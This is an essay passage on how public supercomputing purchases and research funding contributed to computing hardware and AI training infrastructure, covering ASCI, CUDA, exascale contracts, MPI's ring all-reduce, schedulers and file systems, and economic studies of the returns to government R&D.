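A laboratory does not always know which machine it wants, so as a first buyer it can steer an industry in a bad direction as well as a good one. Los Alamos later described its change of supplier in the 1960s as a smooth transition, but Cameron (2017), in *Purchasing Power*, calls it a contentious negotiation between computing experts and users who disagreed about what computing was for.

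### ASCI and the switch to mass-market parts

When Control Data built the 6600, every processor was custom-made. Intel shipped the first single-chip processor, or microprocessor, in 1971. By the late 1980s microprocessors were improving quickly and selling in volumes that no supercomputer maker could approach, so the learning curve now favoured the personal computer. *Reinventing High Performance Computing* (Reed, Gannon and Dongarra, 2022) describes how cheap, fast microprocessors drove most purpose-built supercomputers out of the market.

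Several federal programmes encouraged machines that split a calculation among many processors, each with its own memory. The programmes helped establish this design, which became the normal way to build a large computer, but they did not create a lasting market for the original machines or save the companies that made them. Thinking Machines, one of the best-known makers, went out of business.

The weapons laboratories became large buyers again in the 1990s. The United States had stopped nuclear testing in 1992, and the laboratories needed another way to judge whether aging warheads would still work. The Accelerated Strategic Computing Initiative (ASCI) paid for simulations and the machines to run them. One simulation of the first stage of a hydrogen bomb took 492 hours on 1,000 processors, according to Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory's *50 Years of Computation* (2002).

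Intel built ASCI Red, the first of the series, for Sandia National Laboratories. It used Pentium Pro processors, which Intel also sold for office computers, and passed a trillion FLOP/s. IBM and Silicon Graphics supplied the next two, Blue Pacific and Blue Mountain. In *Delivering Insight*, the history that Livermore commissioned, Larzelere (2009) titles the chapter on those machines "Keeping the Industry Viable", so the laboratories evidently worried that their suppliers might disappear.

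Reed and his co-authors say that the ASCI programme invested only modestly in industrial research and bought mostly standard processors. Japan did the opposite with its Earth Simulator, which cost about $500 million and became the world's fastest computer in 2002. Much of that money helped the electronics company NEC develop its own specialised processors. The American vendors mostly used ASCI to show that commercial technology worked at very large scale. That had some value, because chip makers at the time saw big laboratory machines as advertisements to other customers.

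Researchers were also building their own machines, called Beowulf clusters, from ordinary computers joined by a standard network and usually running the free Linux operating system. Sandia had built one by 1999, according to Route Fifty's *Tera Rex* (1999). By 2004 clusters made up most of the new entries on the TOP500, a twice-yearly ranking of the fastest computers. The National Research Council warned in 2005 that some national security work still needed custom machines.

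Los Alamos went further in borrowing commercial technology with Roadrunner, which in 2008 became the first computer to sustain a thousand trillion FLOP/s on the TOP500's test. It used a version of the Cell processor that Sony, Toshiba and IBM had designed for the PlayStation 3 game console. IBM improved the chip's 64-bit arithmetic for scientific work, but the console business had already paid for the basic design. Nvidia's graphics chips, which most large AI systems now use, also began as products for gamers.

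### Phone and cloud companies set the direction

Reed and his colleagues argued that by 2022 the laboratories had lost most of their influence over chip design. A government that buys a $500 million supercomputer every five years averages $100 million a year, while each big cloud company was spending billions. Amazon could bargain with Intel and AMD as Walmart does with a maker of household goods. Apple, Google and Amazon had also started designing chips for their own phones and data centres. Because they earned their money from phones and services, they did not need to sell those chips to anyone else.

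Reed put the change more mildly in 2023. "Although we still drive innovation, we're not the primary driver anymore," he told a conference, in a talk covered by HPCwire's *ISC Keynote* (2023). Three years later the same three scientists were blunter. Dongarra, Reed and Gannon (2026), in *Ride the Wave, Build the Future*, write that scientists can no longer steer the industry by buying the earliest and largest machines, at least under current purchasing rules. Nvidia's peak speeds, which they list in trillions of FLOP/s, show what the main customers now want:

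| Nvidia generation | 64-bit speed | 16-bit speed | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper (2022) | 67 | 989 | 15 |
| Blackwell (2024) | 40 | 2,250 | 56 |
| Vera Rubin (2026) | 33 | 4,000 | 121 |

Nvidia halved the 64-bit speed that simulation relies on while quadrupling the 16-bit speed that suits AI training. A laboratory that simulates warheads has to adapt its methods, but one that wants to train an AI model benefits from other buyers' demand for AI chips.

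Access may be a bigger problem for a government than influence. In the 1990s, anyone with the money could buy the best microprocessors. Dongarra and colleagues note that Google, Amazon and Microsoft now design some of the most advanced AI chips themselves, and often reserve the newest generations and largest clusters for their own teams and a few partners.

These writers have spent their careers in public supercomputing and are arguing for more public funding for it, so they have a reason to make the situation sound urgent, but their spending comparison is hard to dispute. They also concede that the laboratories' independent role arguably ended decades ago, when clusters of standard processors appeared. The growth of AI has widened an existing gap.

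### When a first buyer matters

Under the learning curve, a public order's effect on an industry depends roughly on how many doublings of cumulative output it adds. In the earlier example, an order for 470,000 chips added more than five doublings and cut the cost by 80%. If the industry had already made 100 million of the same chip, that order would add less than a hundredth of a doubling and cut the cost by about 0.2%.

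Large government orders lead to a wider market only if other buyers want the product. Computer makers could use chips much like those in Minuteman missiles, and carmakers could use Livermore's crash-simulation software. By contrast, the very-high-speed chips of the 1980s met specialised military needs, came with restrictions on civilian use and competed with commercial designs that were already good. A state can still commission a processor and get a machine suited to its needs if it pays for enough of the development, as Japan did with Fujitsu for its Fugaku supercomputer.

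AI companies are the early buyers of the AI chips already on sale, so a government's best remaining chance to be a first buyer is with a kind of computer that has no market yet. Dongarra and colleagues propose a national programme to produce the same scientific results as today's AI data centres with about a hundredth of the energy. They want agencies to spend tens of millions of dollars on large prototypes, let scientists use them for real work and accept that some will fail. AI companies are short of electricity too, so a working design would probably attract civilian customers.

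## What AI training took from public supercomputing

A training cluster consists of AI chips, a network joining them, storage for data and saved copies of the model, and software that makes them work as one machine. Publicly funded research contributed to almost every part, usually years before anyone wanted to train a large language model.

The table grades each contribution by what AI developers would probably have done without it. A contribution is "necessary" if large training runs could hardly have started in the 2010s without it, "accelerating" if somebody else would have supplied it later or in a worse form, and "incidental" if developers had a good substitute. These grades are judgements that cannot be tested.

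| Part of the cluster | Public contribution | Link to AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Language for programming graphics chips | research grants to Stanford | accelerating |
| AMD's AI chips | US exascale research contracts | accelerating for AMD, incidental for the field |
| Exchange of results between chips | the MPI standard and research around it | accelerating, the strongest link |
| Job scheduler | Slurm, written at Livermore | incidental |
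| File system | Lustre, developed with laboratory money | incidental |
| Early large GPU machines | Titan and Summit | incidental (Titan), accelerating (Summit) |

None of the public links counts as necessary. The video games market comes closer than any of them.

### From games to CUDA

A graphics processing unit (GPU) works out the colour of every pixel on a screen. The calculation is short and much the same for each pixel, so the chip has many simple processors working at the same time. Around 2000, games studios wanted more realism, so chip makers let them write tiny programs to run for every pixel. Ian Buck, then at Stanford, recalls in Nvidia's *Inside the Programming Evolution of GPU Computing* that these programs had four instructions, or perhaps eight.

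Scientists saw that graphics chips offered cheap arithmetic, but the chips accepted only drawing commands. Early users therefore recast their calculations as graphics (Dally, Keckler and Kirk, 2021). A physicist might load a table of numbers as an image, tell the chip to draw a rectangle, and read the answers from the resulting colours.

*Brook for GPUs* (Buck, Foley and colleagues, 2004) presented a programming language that hid all this. Brook added streams and kernels to the common language C. A stream is a long list of similar records, and a kernel is a function that the chip applies to each record separately. Since no record depends on another, the chip can process as many at once as it has processors. Neural networks suit this approach because training consists mostly of multiplying large grids of numbers, and a chip can calculate each entry of the result independently.

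In his 2004 talk *Stream Programming Environments*, Buck's supervisor, Pat Hanrahan, listed the funders as DARPA, the Department of Energy and four companies (ATI, IBM, Nvidia and Sony). He gave no amounts, so the public share is unknown. In the same slides, he credited games and media with driving the GPU market.

Buck joined Nvidia in 2005 to start CUDA, the system that lets programmers use Nvidia's chips for general calculation. He said in 3DTested's *Exclusive Interview* that he had one other engineer at first and that Nvidia had already been supporting his research. Bill Dally, who led the related Stanford project Merrimac, later became Nvidia's chief scientist.

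Nvidia might have built CUDA without the Stanford work, since its main rival, ATI, was moving the same way. GfxSpeak's *2007* reports that ATI announced its "stream computing" plans first, in September 2006, and showed a seismic study running 20 times faster. That suggests general-purpose GPUs were coming anyway. But AMD, which bought ATI that year, promoted Brook as its programming language, so both chip makers drew on the same partly public research. The grants probably made a usable system available sooner, and they paid to train some of the people who built it.

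Scientific customers then influenced the hardware. Dally and colleagues say GPUs gained 64-bit arithmetic, easier programming and better resistance to faults for these users. AI training has little use for 64-bit arithmetic but benefits from the other two.

### Two consumer cards

In autumn 2012 Oak Ridge switched on Titan, a supercomputer with 18,688 Nvidia GPUs. That same autumn, a neural network called AlexNet won the main international image recognition contest with an error rate of 15.3%, against 26.2% for the next best entry. Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto had trained it for five to six days on two GTX 580 GPUs, which Nvidia sold to gamers for about $500 each.

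Peddie (2025), in *What Started as a Pixel Pusher Became the Heart of AI*, treats AlexNet as the catalyst for deep learning on GPUs. After AlexNet, which needed no public computer, chip makers added the features that define today's AI chips: faster memory, faster links between chips, and circuits for multiplying grids of low-precision numbers.

AlexNet needed CUDA, in which Krizhevsky wrote the training program, and it needed a university. The University of Toronto is public, and Canadian public bodies had supported Hinton's field through years when few companies cared about it. AlexNet therefore supports the case for public research funding, but it also suggests that deep learning did not require a national supercomputer.

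The games market is the best candidate for something AI training could not have developed without. Gamers bought millions of GPUs, which paid for new designs every year or two and made GPUs affordable for students. In the financial year that ended in January 2013, Nvidia earned most of its revenue from graphics and spent about $1.1 billion on research and development, far more than any science budget offered a single chip maker.

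### What the exascale contracts paid for

In 2012 the Department of Energy started paying companies to research parts for an exascale computer, one that performs 10^18 operations per second in 64-bit arithmetic. The programmes were called FastForward, DesignForward and PathForward. The Exascale Computing Project's *“Forward” Projects Boost U.S. Leadership in Advanced Computing and Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives $197 million for the first four rounds. The last and largest round, PathForward, was worth $258 million when the project announced it in 2017. Companies had to pay at least 40% of the cost and kept the rights to what they invented.

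The five rounds provided about $455 million in federal money, shared among AMD, Cray, IBM, Intel, Nvidia and others. That total is less than half of what Nvidia alone spent on research in the year to January 2013.

The money mattered most to AMD, which had few data-centre customers when the programme began, as The Next Platform's *AMD's Long And Winding Road To The Hybrid CPU-GPU Instinct MI300A* (2024) points out. AMD's first award was up to $9.6 million for processors and $3 million for memory, according to R&D World's *AMD awarded $12.6 million by U.S. Department of Energy* (2012).

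AMD's researchers later published an unusually candid history of the work, *A Research Retrospective on the AMD Exascale Computing Journey* (Loh, Schulte and colleagues, 2023). They had planned to put an ordinary processor, a GPU and fast memory in one package, and they designed it four times between 2012 and 2018. Each version had problems with heat, layout or memory stacks that nobody could yet manufacture. Other ideas, such as optical links and processors built into memory, were not ready in time. Frontier, the first official exascale machine, opened at Oak Ridge in 2022 with the processor and GPUs in separate packages. The combined chip, the MI300A, came later, for Livermore's El Capitan.

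Two results were clearly used in AI. AMD's team had the idea of removing the graphics circuits from a GPU, which led to CDNA, the design behind the company's AI accelerators. The researchers also studied memory faults in machines at the national laboratories, and their findings improved error correction in the HBM3 memory standard, which Nvidia's AI chips have also used.

But Loh and colleagues say AMD was already selling a combined processor and GPU in 2011 and was well on the way to using stacked memory. Smith, Loh and colleagues (2024), in *Realizing the AMD Exascale Heterogeneous Processor Vision*, write that the market for machine learning steered the second generation. Between Frontier's chip and El Capitan's, each computing unit's speed at 64-bit matrix arithmetic stayed the same, its 16-bit speed doubled, and AMD added 8-bit arithmetic at twice the new 16-bit speed. AMD used the same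 building blocks in the MI300X, which it sells for AI.

The PathForward contracts affected when Nvidia developed new technologies more than which ones it developed. Matthew Bolitho, one of its directors, told the Exascale Computing Project that PathForward gave the company a mandate to start work on technologies it was already considering. Everyone in that account either ran the programme or received money from it, so their praise is less reliable, but Bolitho is more believable because he credits the programme with only a modest effect.

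The programme was also not intended to support AI. Loh and colleagues recall that the department wanted to avoid paying for work that mostly benefited other markets. The AI business still benefited from the programme, even though it was designed to prevent large spillovers.

### How the chips share results

The most useful thing AI developers took from supercomputing was a way to make many chips work on one problem. In the simplest form of large-scale training, each chip holds a full copy of the model, processes different examples and produces a gradient, a list with one suggested adjustment for every weight. Before changing its weights, each chip needs the sum of all the chips' gradients, or the copies will no longer match. Supercomputer programmers call the operation that computes this sum and gives it to every chip an all-reduce.

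In the 1980s, each maker of parallel computers had its own commands for passing data between processors, so scientists had to rewrite their simulation programs for each maker's machines. *Durable Engines of Discovery*, in Communications of the ACM, says the Department of Energy and the National Science Foundation sponsored a working group in 1992. About 20 people from laboratories, universities and companies agreed on a common set of commands, which they released in 1994 as the Message Passing Interface (MPI). Federal money also paid for the early software that showed MPI worked. Jack Dongarra, who wrote the article, was in the group.

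MPI specifies the result of an all-reduce but leaves programmers to find a fast way to compute it. The obvious method, in which one chip receives every gradient, adds them up and sends back the total, is slow when there are many chips. With 1,000 chips, that chip has to receive 999 full gradients while the rest wait.

The ring all-reduce avoids the bottleneck. Take four chips in a circle, numbered 1 to 4, each of which sends only to the next. Every chip cuts its gradient into four equal pieces, A, B, C and D. All four chips send at once, each passing on a different piece:

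| Step | Piece A | Piece B | Piece C | Piece D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (add) | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 1 |
| 2 (add) | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 1 | 1 → 2 |
| 3 (add) | 3 → 4 | 4 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 |
| 4 (copy) | 4 → 1 | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 |
| 5 (copy) | 1 → 2 | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 1 |
| 6 (copy) | 2 → 3 | 3 → 4 | 4 → 1 | 1 → 2 |

Suppose the first number in piece A is 5 on chip 1, 2 on chip 2, 7 on chip 3 and 1 on chip 4. In step 1, chip 1 sends its 5 to chip 2, which adds its own 2 to get 7. In step 2, chip 3 receives that 7 and adds its own 7 to get 14. In step 3, chip 4 adds its 1 to get 15, the complete sum. The other pieces have gone round the same way, so each chip now holds one finished piece. In steps 4 to 6, the finished pieces travel round the circle again, and the chips copy what they receive instead of adding to it. At the end, all four chips have the complete sum of every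 piece.

Each chip has sent six quarter-size pieces, or 1.5 gradients' worth of data. With N chips and a gradient of size S, it sends

2 × (N − 1)/N × S

which never reaches 2S, however many chips join. Pitch Patarasuk and Xin Yuan of Florida State University published the method for ordinary computer clusters in 2009 and showed that no all-reduce can get by with less data per machine. The weakness is delay. The number of steps, 2(N − 1), grows with the circle, and each step has a small fixed delay.

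Baidu, the Chinese search company, brought the ring into deep learning. Its Silicon Valley laboratory used an MPI-based version for speech recognition and in 2017 released code for others to use, describing the work as bringing HPC techniques to deep learning. Uber's engineers built on that code because the standard version of Google's TensorFlow wasted about half the capacity of 128 GPUs. Their library, Horovod, modelled its commands on MPI's. Nvidia's communication library, NCCL, also used rings, and PyTorch, the most common AI programming framework, calls NCCL. When rings became too slow for very large clusters, Nvidia in 2019 added a tree-shaped method that researchers had published for MPI ten years earlier.

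Training a model that does not fit on one chip requires using the two halves of the ring algorithm separately, and MPI had standard names and definitions for both. In 2021, OpenAI's engineers wrote that their biggest jobs ran on MPI.

Public supercomputing's contribution was still not strictly necessary for AI training. The ring is simple enough that a good engineer could have reinvented it once the bottleneck became serious, and Google had been training large networks since about 2012 with a different scheme built around central servers. But AI companies got two decades of tested methods free when they needed them, along with programmers who knew how to use them.

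Dongarra's article makes a similar claim for mathematics, that TensorFlow and PyTorch rely on linear algebra routines first written with federal money. The claim is true of the way the routines divide up the work, though chip makers have since rewritten the code for their own hardware. The article goes too far when it credits federally funded laboratories with today's semiconductors, which owe much to private work at Texas Instruments and AT&T.

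### Queues and files

A scheduler decides which job gets which chips and when. Livermore began looking for one in 2001, as it moved to clusters of ordinary computers. In *SLURM*, Jette and Grondona explain that they surveyed the available programs and found none that was simple, portable and able to handle thousands of machines. They wrote their own, called Slurm, under the laboratory's Department of Energy contract and released it as open source.

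Slurm's lead developers founded SchedMD in 2010 to support it, and Nvidia bought the company in December 2025. Nvidia says that developers of foundation models use Slurm to manage training, and that more than half of the world's 100 fastest supercomputers use it. The purchase worried some users, according to The Stack, but the licence limits an owner's control by letting anyone copy the code and continue developing it under another name.

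Slurm does little more for a new laboratory than save it some work, and AI developers can manage without it. OpenAI ran its clusters in 2021 with Kubernetes, a system that Google had created for web services. Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model in 2024 with its own scheduler. Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters* describes how the non-profit institute built a scheduler for large training jobs. In November 2026 Microsoft published *Run Slurm on Kubernetes with Slinky*, a guide to using the two systems together, because researchers know Slurm and infrastructure teams increasingly know Kubernetes.

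Lustre, a file system that spreads each file over many storage servers so thousands of machines can read or write at once, has much the same standing. Peter Braam began it at Carnegie Mellon University in 1999, and the US weapons laboratories paid for much of the development because long simulations, like training runs, must save their state regularly. After Oracle acquired Lustre in 2010 and lost interest, former developers continued work on it at Whamcloud, one of the first five recipients of FastForward money. Cloud companies now rent out Lustre storage. The Swiss used both Lustre and Slurm to train their national model, though Meta again used its own file system.

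### What ran on Titan and Summit

Titan showed that a laboratory could run a very large machine on GPUs, but its AI work was very different from a modern training run. Oak Ridge researchers wrote a program called MENNDL that searched for good neural network designs. It gave each GPU a different small network to train, kept the designs that did best, and varied them for the next round. For a neutrino experiment at Fermilab, it tried about 500,000 networks in a day. The GPUs exchanged almost no data, so Titan was acting as thousands of separate computers, and companies learned little from it about training one big model.

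Summit, which opened in 2018, is a better forerunner. A team from Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, Nvidia and Oak Ridge trained a single network on 27,360 of its GPUs to find cyclones and other extreme weather in climate simulations. The calculation passed 10^18 operations per second in 16-bit arithmetic. The researchers used Horovod and found a fault that had not appeared on smaller clusters. One coordinating process had to receive messages from every GPU before each exchange, and the volume overwhelmed it. They fixed this by relaying the messages through a tree of processes. Mike Houston, a co-author of Brook, worked on the project at Nvidia.

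Nvidia also measured its 2019 tree method on up to 24,576 of Summit's GPUs. Few companies could have run a test that size. The machine Microsoft built for OpenAI, announced two years after Summit opened, had about 10,000 GPUs. Summit let engineers encounter some problems of scale early, though they would have encountered them anyway by about 2021, when companies' own clusters grew large enough.

### Google's separate route

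Google researchers introduced the transformer, the design behind nearly all leading language models, in 2017 with *Attention Is All You Need*. They did not need a large computer for the first version. They trained the larger of their two models in three and a half days on one machine with eight Nvidia GPUs.

Google had also started designing its own AI chip in 2013, after its engineers calculated that voice search could force it to double its data centres if people used it for three minutes a day. The first Tensor Processing Unit (TPU) went into service in 2015 and could run trained models but not train new ones. Later versions could do both, and Google trains its Gemini models on TPUs.

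Gemini shows that a company can now reach the frontier without CUDA or Nvidia's chips, which weakens any claim that the path from Stanford to Nvidia was the only one. It is less informative about 2012, because Google committed to the TPU after neural networks were working well, and much of the evidence that they worked came from experiments on GPUs.

Even Google's AI chip, the TPU, builds on publicly funded research. Its core is a systolic array, a grid of small multipliers that pass numbers to their neighbours every clock cycle. H. T. Kung and Charles Leiserson described the idea at Carnegie Mellon in the late 1970s, with federal research money. Google used it in the TPU more than thirty years later, without any government order.

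## Testing the claim beyond the famous successes

People who argue for public spending on computing usually start with the internet because it worked. Suppose an agency funds ten programmes at $200 million each. Nine produce nothing of commercial value and the tenth produces $3 billion. The tenth alone returns $15 for every dollar spent on it, but the agency gets back only $1.50 per dollar across all ten. Even $1.50 overstates the benefit of public funding if a company would have developed the winning technology a few years later.

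A fairer test would cover every grant or contract in a programme, including the failures. It would compare the firms, places or fields that got money with similar ones that got less for reasons unrelated to their prospects. A lottery would be ideal, but governments rarely award research money that way, so economists look for quirks of rules or politics that had much the same effect. The study would also have to run for a decade or more and include firms outside the programme, because some of them gain from research they did not pay for and others lose staff to the programme.

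Even a careful study of one programme can mislead if that programme was unusual. In *Government Funding for R&D and Productivity Growth*, Clancy makes this point about the many good studies of individual grant schemes. This is a reason to also look at research on whole economies.

### How companies respond to public money

Public funding might replace private funding if companies let the state pay for work they would have done anyway. *The Intellectual Spoils of War* (Moretti, Steinwender and van Reenen, 2025) tests for this with data on individual French firms and on industries across the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries.

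Governments often favour industries that are already doing well, so it is hard to tell whether public money causes companies to do more research. "The Intellectual Spoils of War?" addresses this problem by using defence budgets. When a country's total defence research budget rises, the paper uses each industry's usual share to predict how much that industry will gain, so aerospace should gain a lot and food processing almost nothing. The prediction depends on military policy and not on how promising aerospace looks that year. A 10% increase in publicly funded research led companies in the same industry to increase their own research by roughly 5%, and productivity rose somewhat too. The main weakness is that a military build-up also brings orders for aircraft and missiles, so companies may have spent more on research partly because they expected more sales.

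At the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the largest funder of US biomedical research, chance partly decides which grants get funded. Committees rank applications by scientific field, but the money comes from institutes that each cover particular diseases and have their own budgets. Of two equally good proposals near the cut-off, one may get funded only because the institute for its disease had money left. *Public R&D Investments and Private-sector Patenting* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and colleagues, 2015) uses these chance differences in funding to estimate that an extra $10 million in grants leads to 2.3 more private-sector patents. An earlier draft put the figure at 3.1, according to NBER's *NIH Funding Spurs Private Patenting* (2015), so the exact figure depends on the method.

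This is good evidence that the grants caused the patents, but it is hard to apply to computing. Drug companies patent nearly every product, and a single patent can protect billions in sales. Software companies rely on patents much less, and a grant that produced something like TCP/IP would barely add to a patent count.

### Two national emergencies

The Second World War brought the largest sudden increase in research funding in US history. The Office of Scientific Research and Development signed more than 2,200 contracts with companies and universities between 1940 and 1945, worth over $9 billion in 2022 prices. At the peak, the government was paying for the research behind nearly one in eight US patents. Radar, mass-produced penicillin and early work on the atomic bomb came from this office.

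Gross and Sampat (2023), in *America, Jump-Started*, collected records of every contract, including the obscure ones. They grouped patents into clusters, each covering one technology in one county, and compared clusters where the office had funded many of the 1940s patents with clusters where it had funded few. Patenting had followed similar trends in both groups before the war. By 1970 the clusters with the most wartime money were producing 40 to 50% more patents a year than those with none. In the county that contains MIT, the centre of radar research, electronics patents in 1960 were ten times their pre-war level.

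New firms started up, others moved in, and employment in related industries increased. The contractors' own later patents do not account for this growth. Later federal money helped, but the clusters did not depend on it. This is strong evidence that a temporary public programme can start an industry that then sustains itself, which the internet's history only suggests.

The office gave its contracts to the best researchers it could find, so some of their home towns might have done well in electronics anyway. The similar pre-war trends reduce that worry but cannot remove it. The war itself is a bigger problem for a ministry that wants to copy the programme, because it gave the office urgent customers and let it recruit almost any scientist in the country. In *The World War II Crisis Innovation Model*, Gross and Sampat warn against assuming that the results apply in other settings.

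The space race is a useful comparison because it was also large and urgent, but its results were weaker. In *Moonshot*, Kantor and Whalley (2025) used declassified CIA assessments of Soviet space technology to identify which counties had industries suited to space work before NASA started spending. They did not rely on NASA's choice of contractors because the agency may have favoured places that were already growing. Florida State University (2026), where Kantor works, explains that the CIA documents show which kinds of research mattered for space, independently of NASA's contracting decisions.

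Kantor and Whalley followed the counties from 1947 to 1992. Manufacturers in space-related industries produced more, hired more people and invested more where NASA's contractors did their research. But the spending did not bring lasting productivity gains, as the two discuss in an interview with the American Economic Association. The effects were about the size expected from other kinds of government spending. Kantor and Whalley called them "meaningful" in a 2023 draft but "only modest" in the published paper.

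Their comparison between counties may miss some of the most important benefits because it largely cancels out gains that all counties share. If Apollo's orders helped make chips cheaper, as the record of early chip purchases suggests, manufacturers in every county could buy them at the lower price.

### The return on all government research

In *The Returns to Government R&D*, Fieldhouse and Mertens (2023) tried to measure such nationwide gains. They examined budget documents, committee reports and newspaper coverage for 257 large changes in research funding at five US agencies between 1947 and 2019. They excluded 46 changes, such as the 2009 stimulus, that Congress had made because of short-term economic conditions, since a recession can itself affect later productivity. Most of the remaining changes had a specific purpose, such as landing on the moon or reducing deaths from cancer.

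They then tracked total factor productivity, the part of output growth that extra labour and equipment do not explain. They also measured research capital, the value of past research spending minus an allowance for outdated knowledge. After an increase in civilian funding large enough to raise the government's research capital by 1%, productivity hardly changed for several years, so a five-year study would have shown no effect. Productivity then rose slowly, and after 15 years it was about 0.2% higher than it would otherwise have been.

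Some of that rise came from states and cities building more schools and roads in the same period. Fieldhouse and Mertens remove this part to get an elasticity, the percentage change in productivity for each 1% change in government research capital:

| Funding changes used | Elasticity | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Civilian | 0.11 | 0.09 to 0.15 |
| Civilian, without NASA | 0.11 | 0.08 to 0.20 |
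| Civilian, without NASA, separating out defence research | 0.11 | −2.00 or lower to 0.58 |
| Defence | −0.13 | −1.20 to 0.04 |

The estimate for civilian research is stable, but its precision depends heavily on data from the space race. Excluding NASA and estimating a separate effect for defence research widens the interval enough to include no benefit. Leaving out the late 1950s and early 1960s also weakens the result.

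To see what the elasticity means in dollars, take an economy that produces $30 trillion a year, about the size of the US economy. Civilian research capital has averaged 3.9% of output since the war, which would be $1.17 trillion. Increasing it by 1% costs $11.7 billion. The elasticity for civilian research alone is about 0.06, because civilian research makes up roughly half of the government's total. Output therefore rises by 0.06%, or $18 billion a year:

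$18 billion ÷ $11.7 billion ≈ 1.54

Each extra dollar of research capital eventually adds about $1.54 to output every year, if the government keeps replacing what becomes obsolete. This simple calculation treats the whole economy as if it were the business sector. The paper's own estimates of the annual return range from 140% to 210%, which is very high for any investment.

We can't apply that rate to a $600 million supercomputer and conclude that it adds more than $900 million a year. The US national accounts mostly record large research facilities and equipment as buildings and equipment, so research capital leaves out much of the cost of such machines. The changes in funding also came mainly from NASA and the NIH, with little from the Department of Energy. The return is an average over all kinds of civilian research, most of it unrelated to computing.

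NASA's funding alone gives almost the same productivity gain, about 0.2%, which is hard to reconcile with Kantor and Whalley's finding. Both could be right if most of the benefit went to industries and places that did no space work. But something else about the 1960s and 1970s may also have raised national productivity, and that is hard to rule out with only one country's history. It is reassuring that Dyèvre (2024), whose paper Fieldhouse and Mertens discuss, gets a similar answer by an unrelated method. He uses the fact that some patent examiners are more lenient than others, so whether a patent is granted depends partly on luck. He attributes about a third of the post-war slowdown in US productivity growth to the decline in government research spending. Fieldhouse and Mertens attribute a fifth to a quarter of the slowdown after the 1960s to that decline.

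### Defence research

The Defense Department paid for ARPANET, and Fieldhouse and Mertens could not establish even whether defence research had a positive effect. Secrecy is one likely reason, since a company cannot use a classified result. The kind of work also matters. Up to 66 cents of each extra defence research dollar went to development, the turning of existing knowledge into products such as missiles, while up to 32 cents of each extra civilian dollar went to basic research. ARPA's computing office published its results and supported universities, so the average defence programme is a poor guide to what the office achieved.

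Antolin-Diaz and Surico (2025) are more positive about defence. They find that increases in US military spending raise productivity in the long run, and they attribute this to the share spent on research. Together with Moretti and colleagues' results, this suggests that military research has some civilian benefit, but the size of that benefit remains very uncertain.

How a ministry words its contracts may matter as much as how much it spends. From 2018 the US Air Force ran two kinds of competition at the same time under a research scheme for small firms: conventional ones, in which officials specified the product they wanted, and open ones, in which companies proposed their own ideas. *Opening Up Military Innovation* (Howell, Rathje and colleagues, 2025) compares companies that narrowly won with companies that narrowly lost. These companies should be much alike, so later differences between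 them probably come from the award.

Open awards led to more commercial innovation and made the military more likely to adopt the firm's technology. Conventional awards had no positive effect on new technology, but they made winners more likely to win further awards of the same type. Howell and colleagues use administrative records from 2003 to 2019, although the open competitions cover only the last two years. Rathje helped run the open programme for the Air Force, which gave him a stake in the result, but the study compares narrow winners with narrow losers, which leaves little room for favouritism. The awards were small, and a company that could use one well might not be able to help build a billion-dollar machine. The finding is still consistent with ARPA's early practice of choosing good people and letting them decide what to build.

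### Do supercomputers themselves pay off?

The evidence on supercomputers is much weaker than the evidence on research grants. *High Performance Computing Instrumentation and Research Productivity in U.S. Universities*, published in 2010, is one of the better-known studies. Amy Apon, a computer scientist who has directed university computing centres, and her colleagues used the TOP500 ranking to identify universities that owned a very fast computer. These universities won more National Science Foundation grants and published more papers, but the advantage faded quickly unless they bought another machine. The foundation helps universities buy such computers and also supported the study.

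A university that wins many grants can afford a better computer, so the causation may run the other way. In 2015 Apon and three co-authors used a more careful method in *Assessing the Effect of High Performance Computing Capabilities on Academic Research Output*. They compared the amount of research that departments produced from similar resources at universities with and without a supercomputer. Chemistry, physics, civil engineering and history departments did better at universities with one, but computer science and economics departments did not. Few historians were running simulations, so the most likely explanation for the history result is that universities with supercomputers differ from others in ways the study did not measure. Those differences could also account for part of the gain in physics.

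Industry surveys report much larger figures. The market research company IDC reported in 2013 that companies earned about $356 in revenue, and about $39 in profit or savings, for each dollar they invested in high-performance computing. The Department of Energy, which owns many of the largest public machines, paid for the study. IDC's supercomputing analysts later became a separate company, Hyperion Research, which continued the surveys and reported average revenue above $500 per dollar invested.

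These numbers are weak evidence that the computing caused the returns. IDC collected examples of successful projects, largely from the organisations that ran them. If an engine maker uses simulation to design a better engine, the calculation divides the engine's revenue by the cost of the computing alone, even though that revenue also depends on the company's engineers, factories and sales staff. It also leaves out what the company would have earned by designing the engine another way. The surveys show only that industrial users find supercomputers valuable.

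Craig Stewart of Indiana University and colleagues took a more modest approach to XSEDE, a national service that helped US researchers use shared supercomputers. They estimated that universities would have paid more to get the same services separately than XSEDE cost. Several of them worked for XSEDE, which the National Science Foundation funded. Their method can show that sharing is cheaper than buying separately, but it relies on the assumption that the universities needed the services.

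A public centre could run a better test with records it already has. Committees score applications for computer time, as NIH committees do for grants. Researchers could compare applicants just above and just below the cut-off, following their papers, patents and start-ups for ten years. This would measure the effect on the machine's users, but measuring its influence on chip makers would need a different method.

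### The tyre-tracks chart

In 1995 the National Research Council published a chart that advocates of public computing research have used ever since. It appeared in a review of the federal high-performance computing programme, and the council has updated it several times. Each technology has three parallel lines along a timeline, showing the years of university research (mostly federally funded), company research and products on sale. The third line changes when the industry's annual sales reach a billion dollars. Arrows show ideas and people moving between the lines. The chart is nicknamed after the tyre tracks it resembles.

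The chart's row for RISC processors, which run faster by using a small set of simple instructions, lists university projects at Berkeley and Stanford alongside IBM's 801 project, followed by products from Sun, Silicon Graphics, IBM and Hewlett-Packard. The chart shows that research commonly began ten to twenty years before sales reached a billion dollars, which is longer than most companies plan ahead or most politicians stay in office. It also shows that ideas often moved back and forth between universities and companies, so it is too simple to say that universities invent and companies sell.

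But the chart cannot show what public money caused. IBM started the 801 before the Berkeley and Stanford projects, so companies might have sold RISC processors without federal grants, though perhaps fewer of them. The chart includes only technologies that became large industries, so readers can't use it to calculate a success rate. It also gives no costs, so they can't calculate the return on public research from the industries' sales.

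### Strategic Computing

Two of the largest government computing programmes of the 1980s missed their main aims. They are famous failures, so they are no more representative than the internet, but they show what can go wrong when an agency has plenty of money and a plan.

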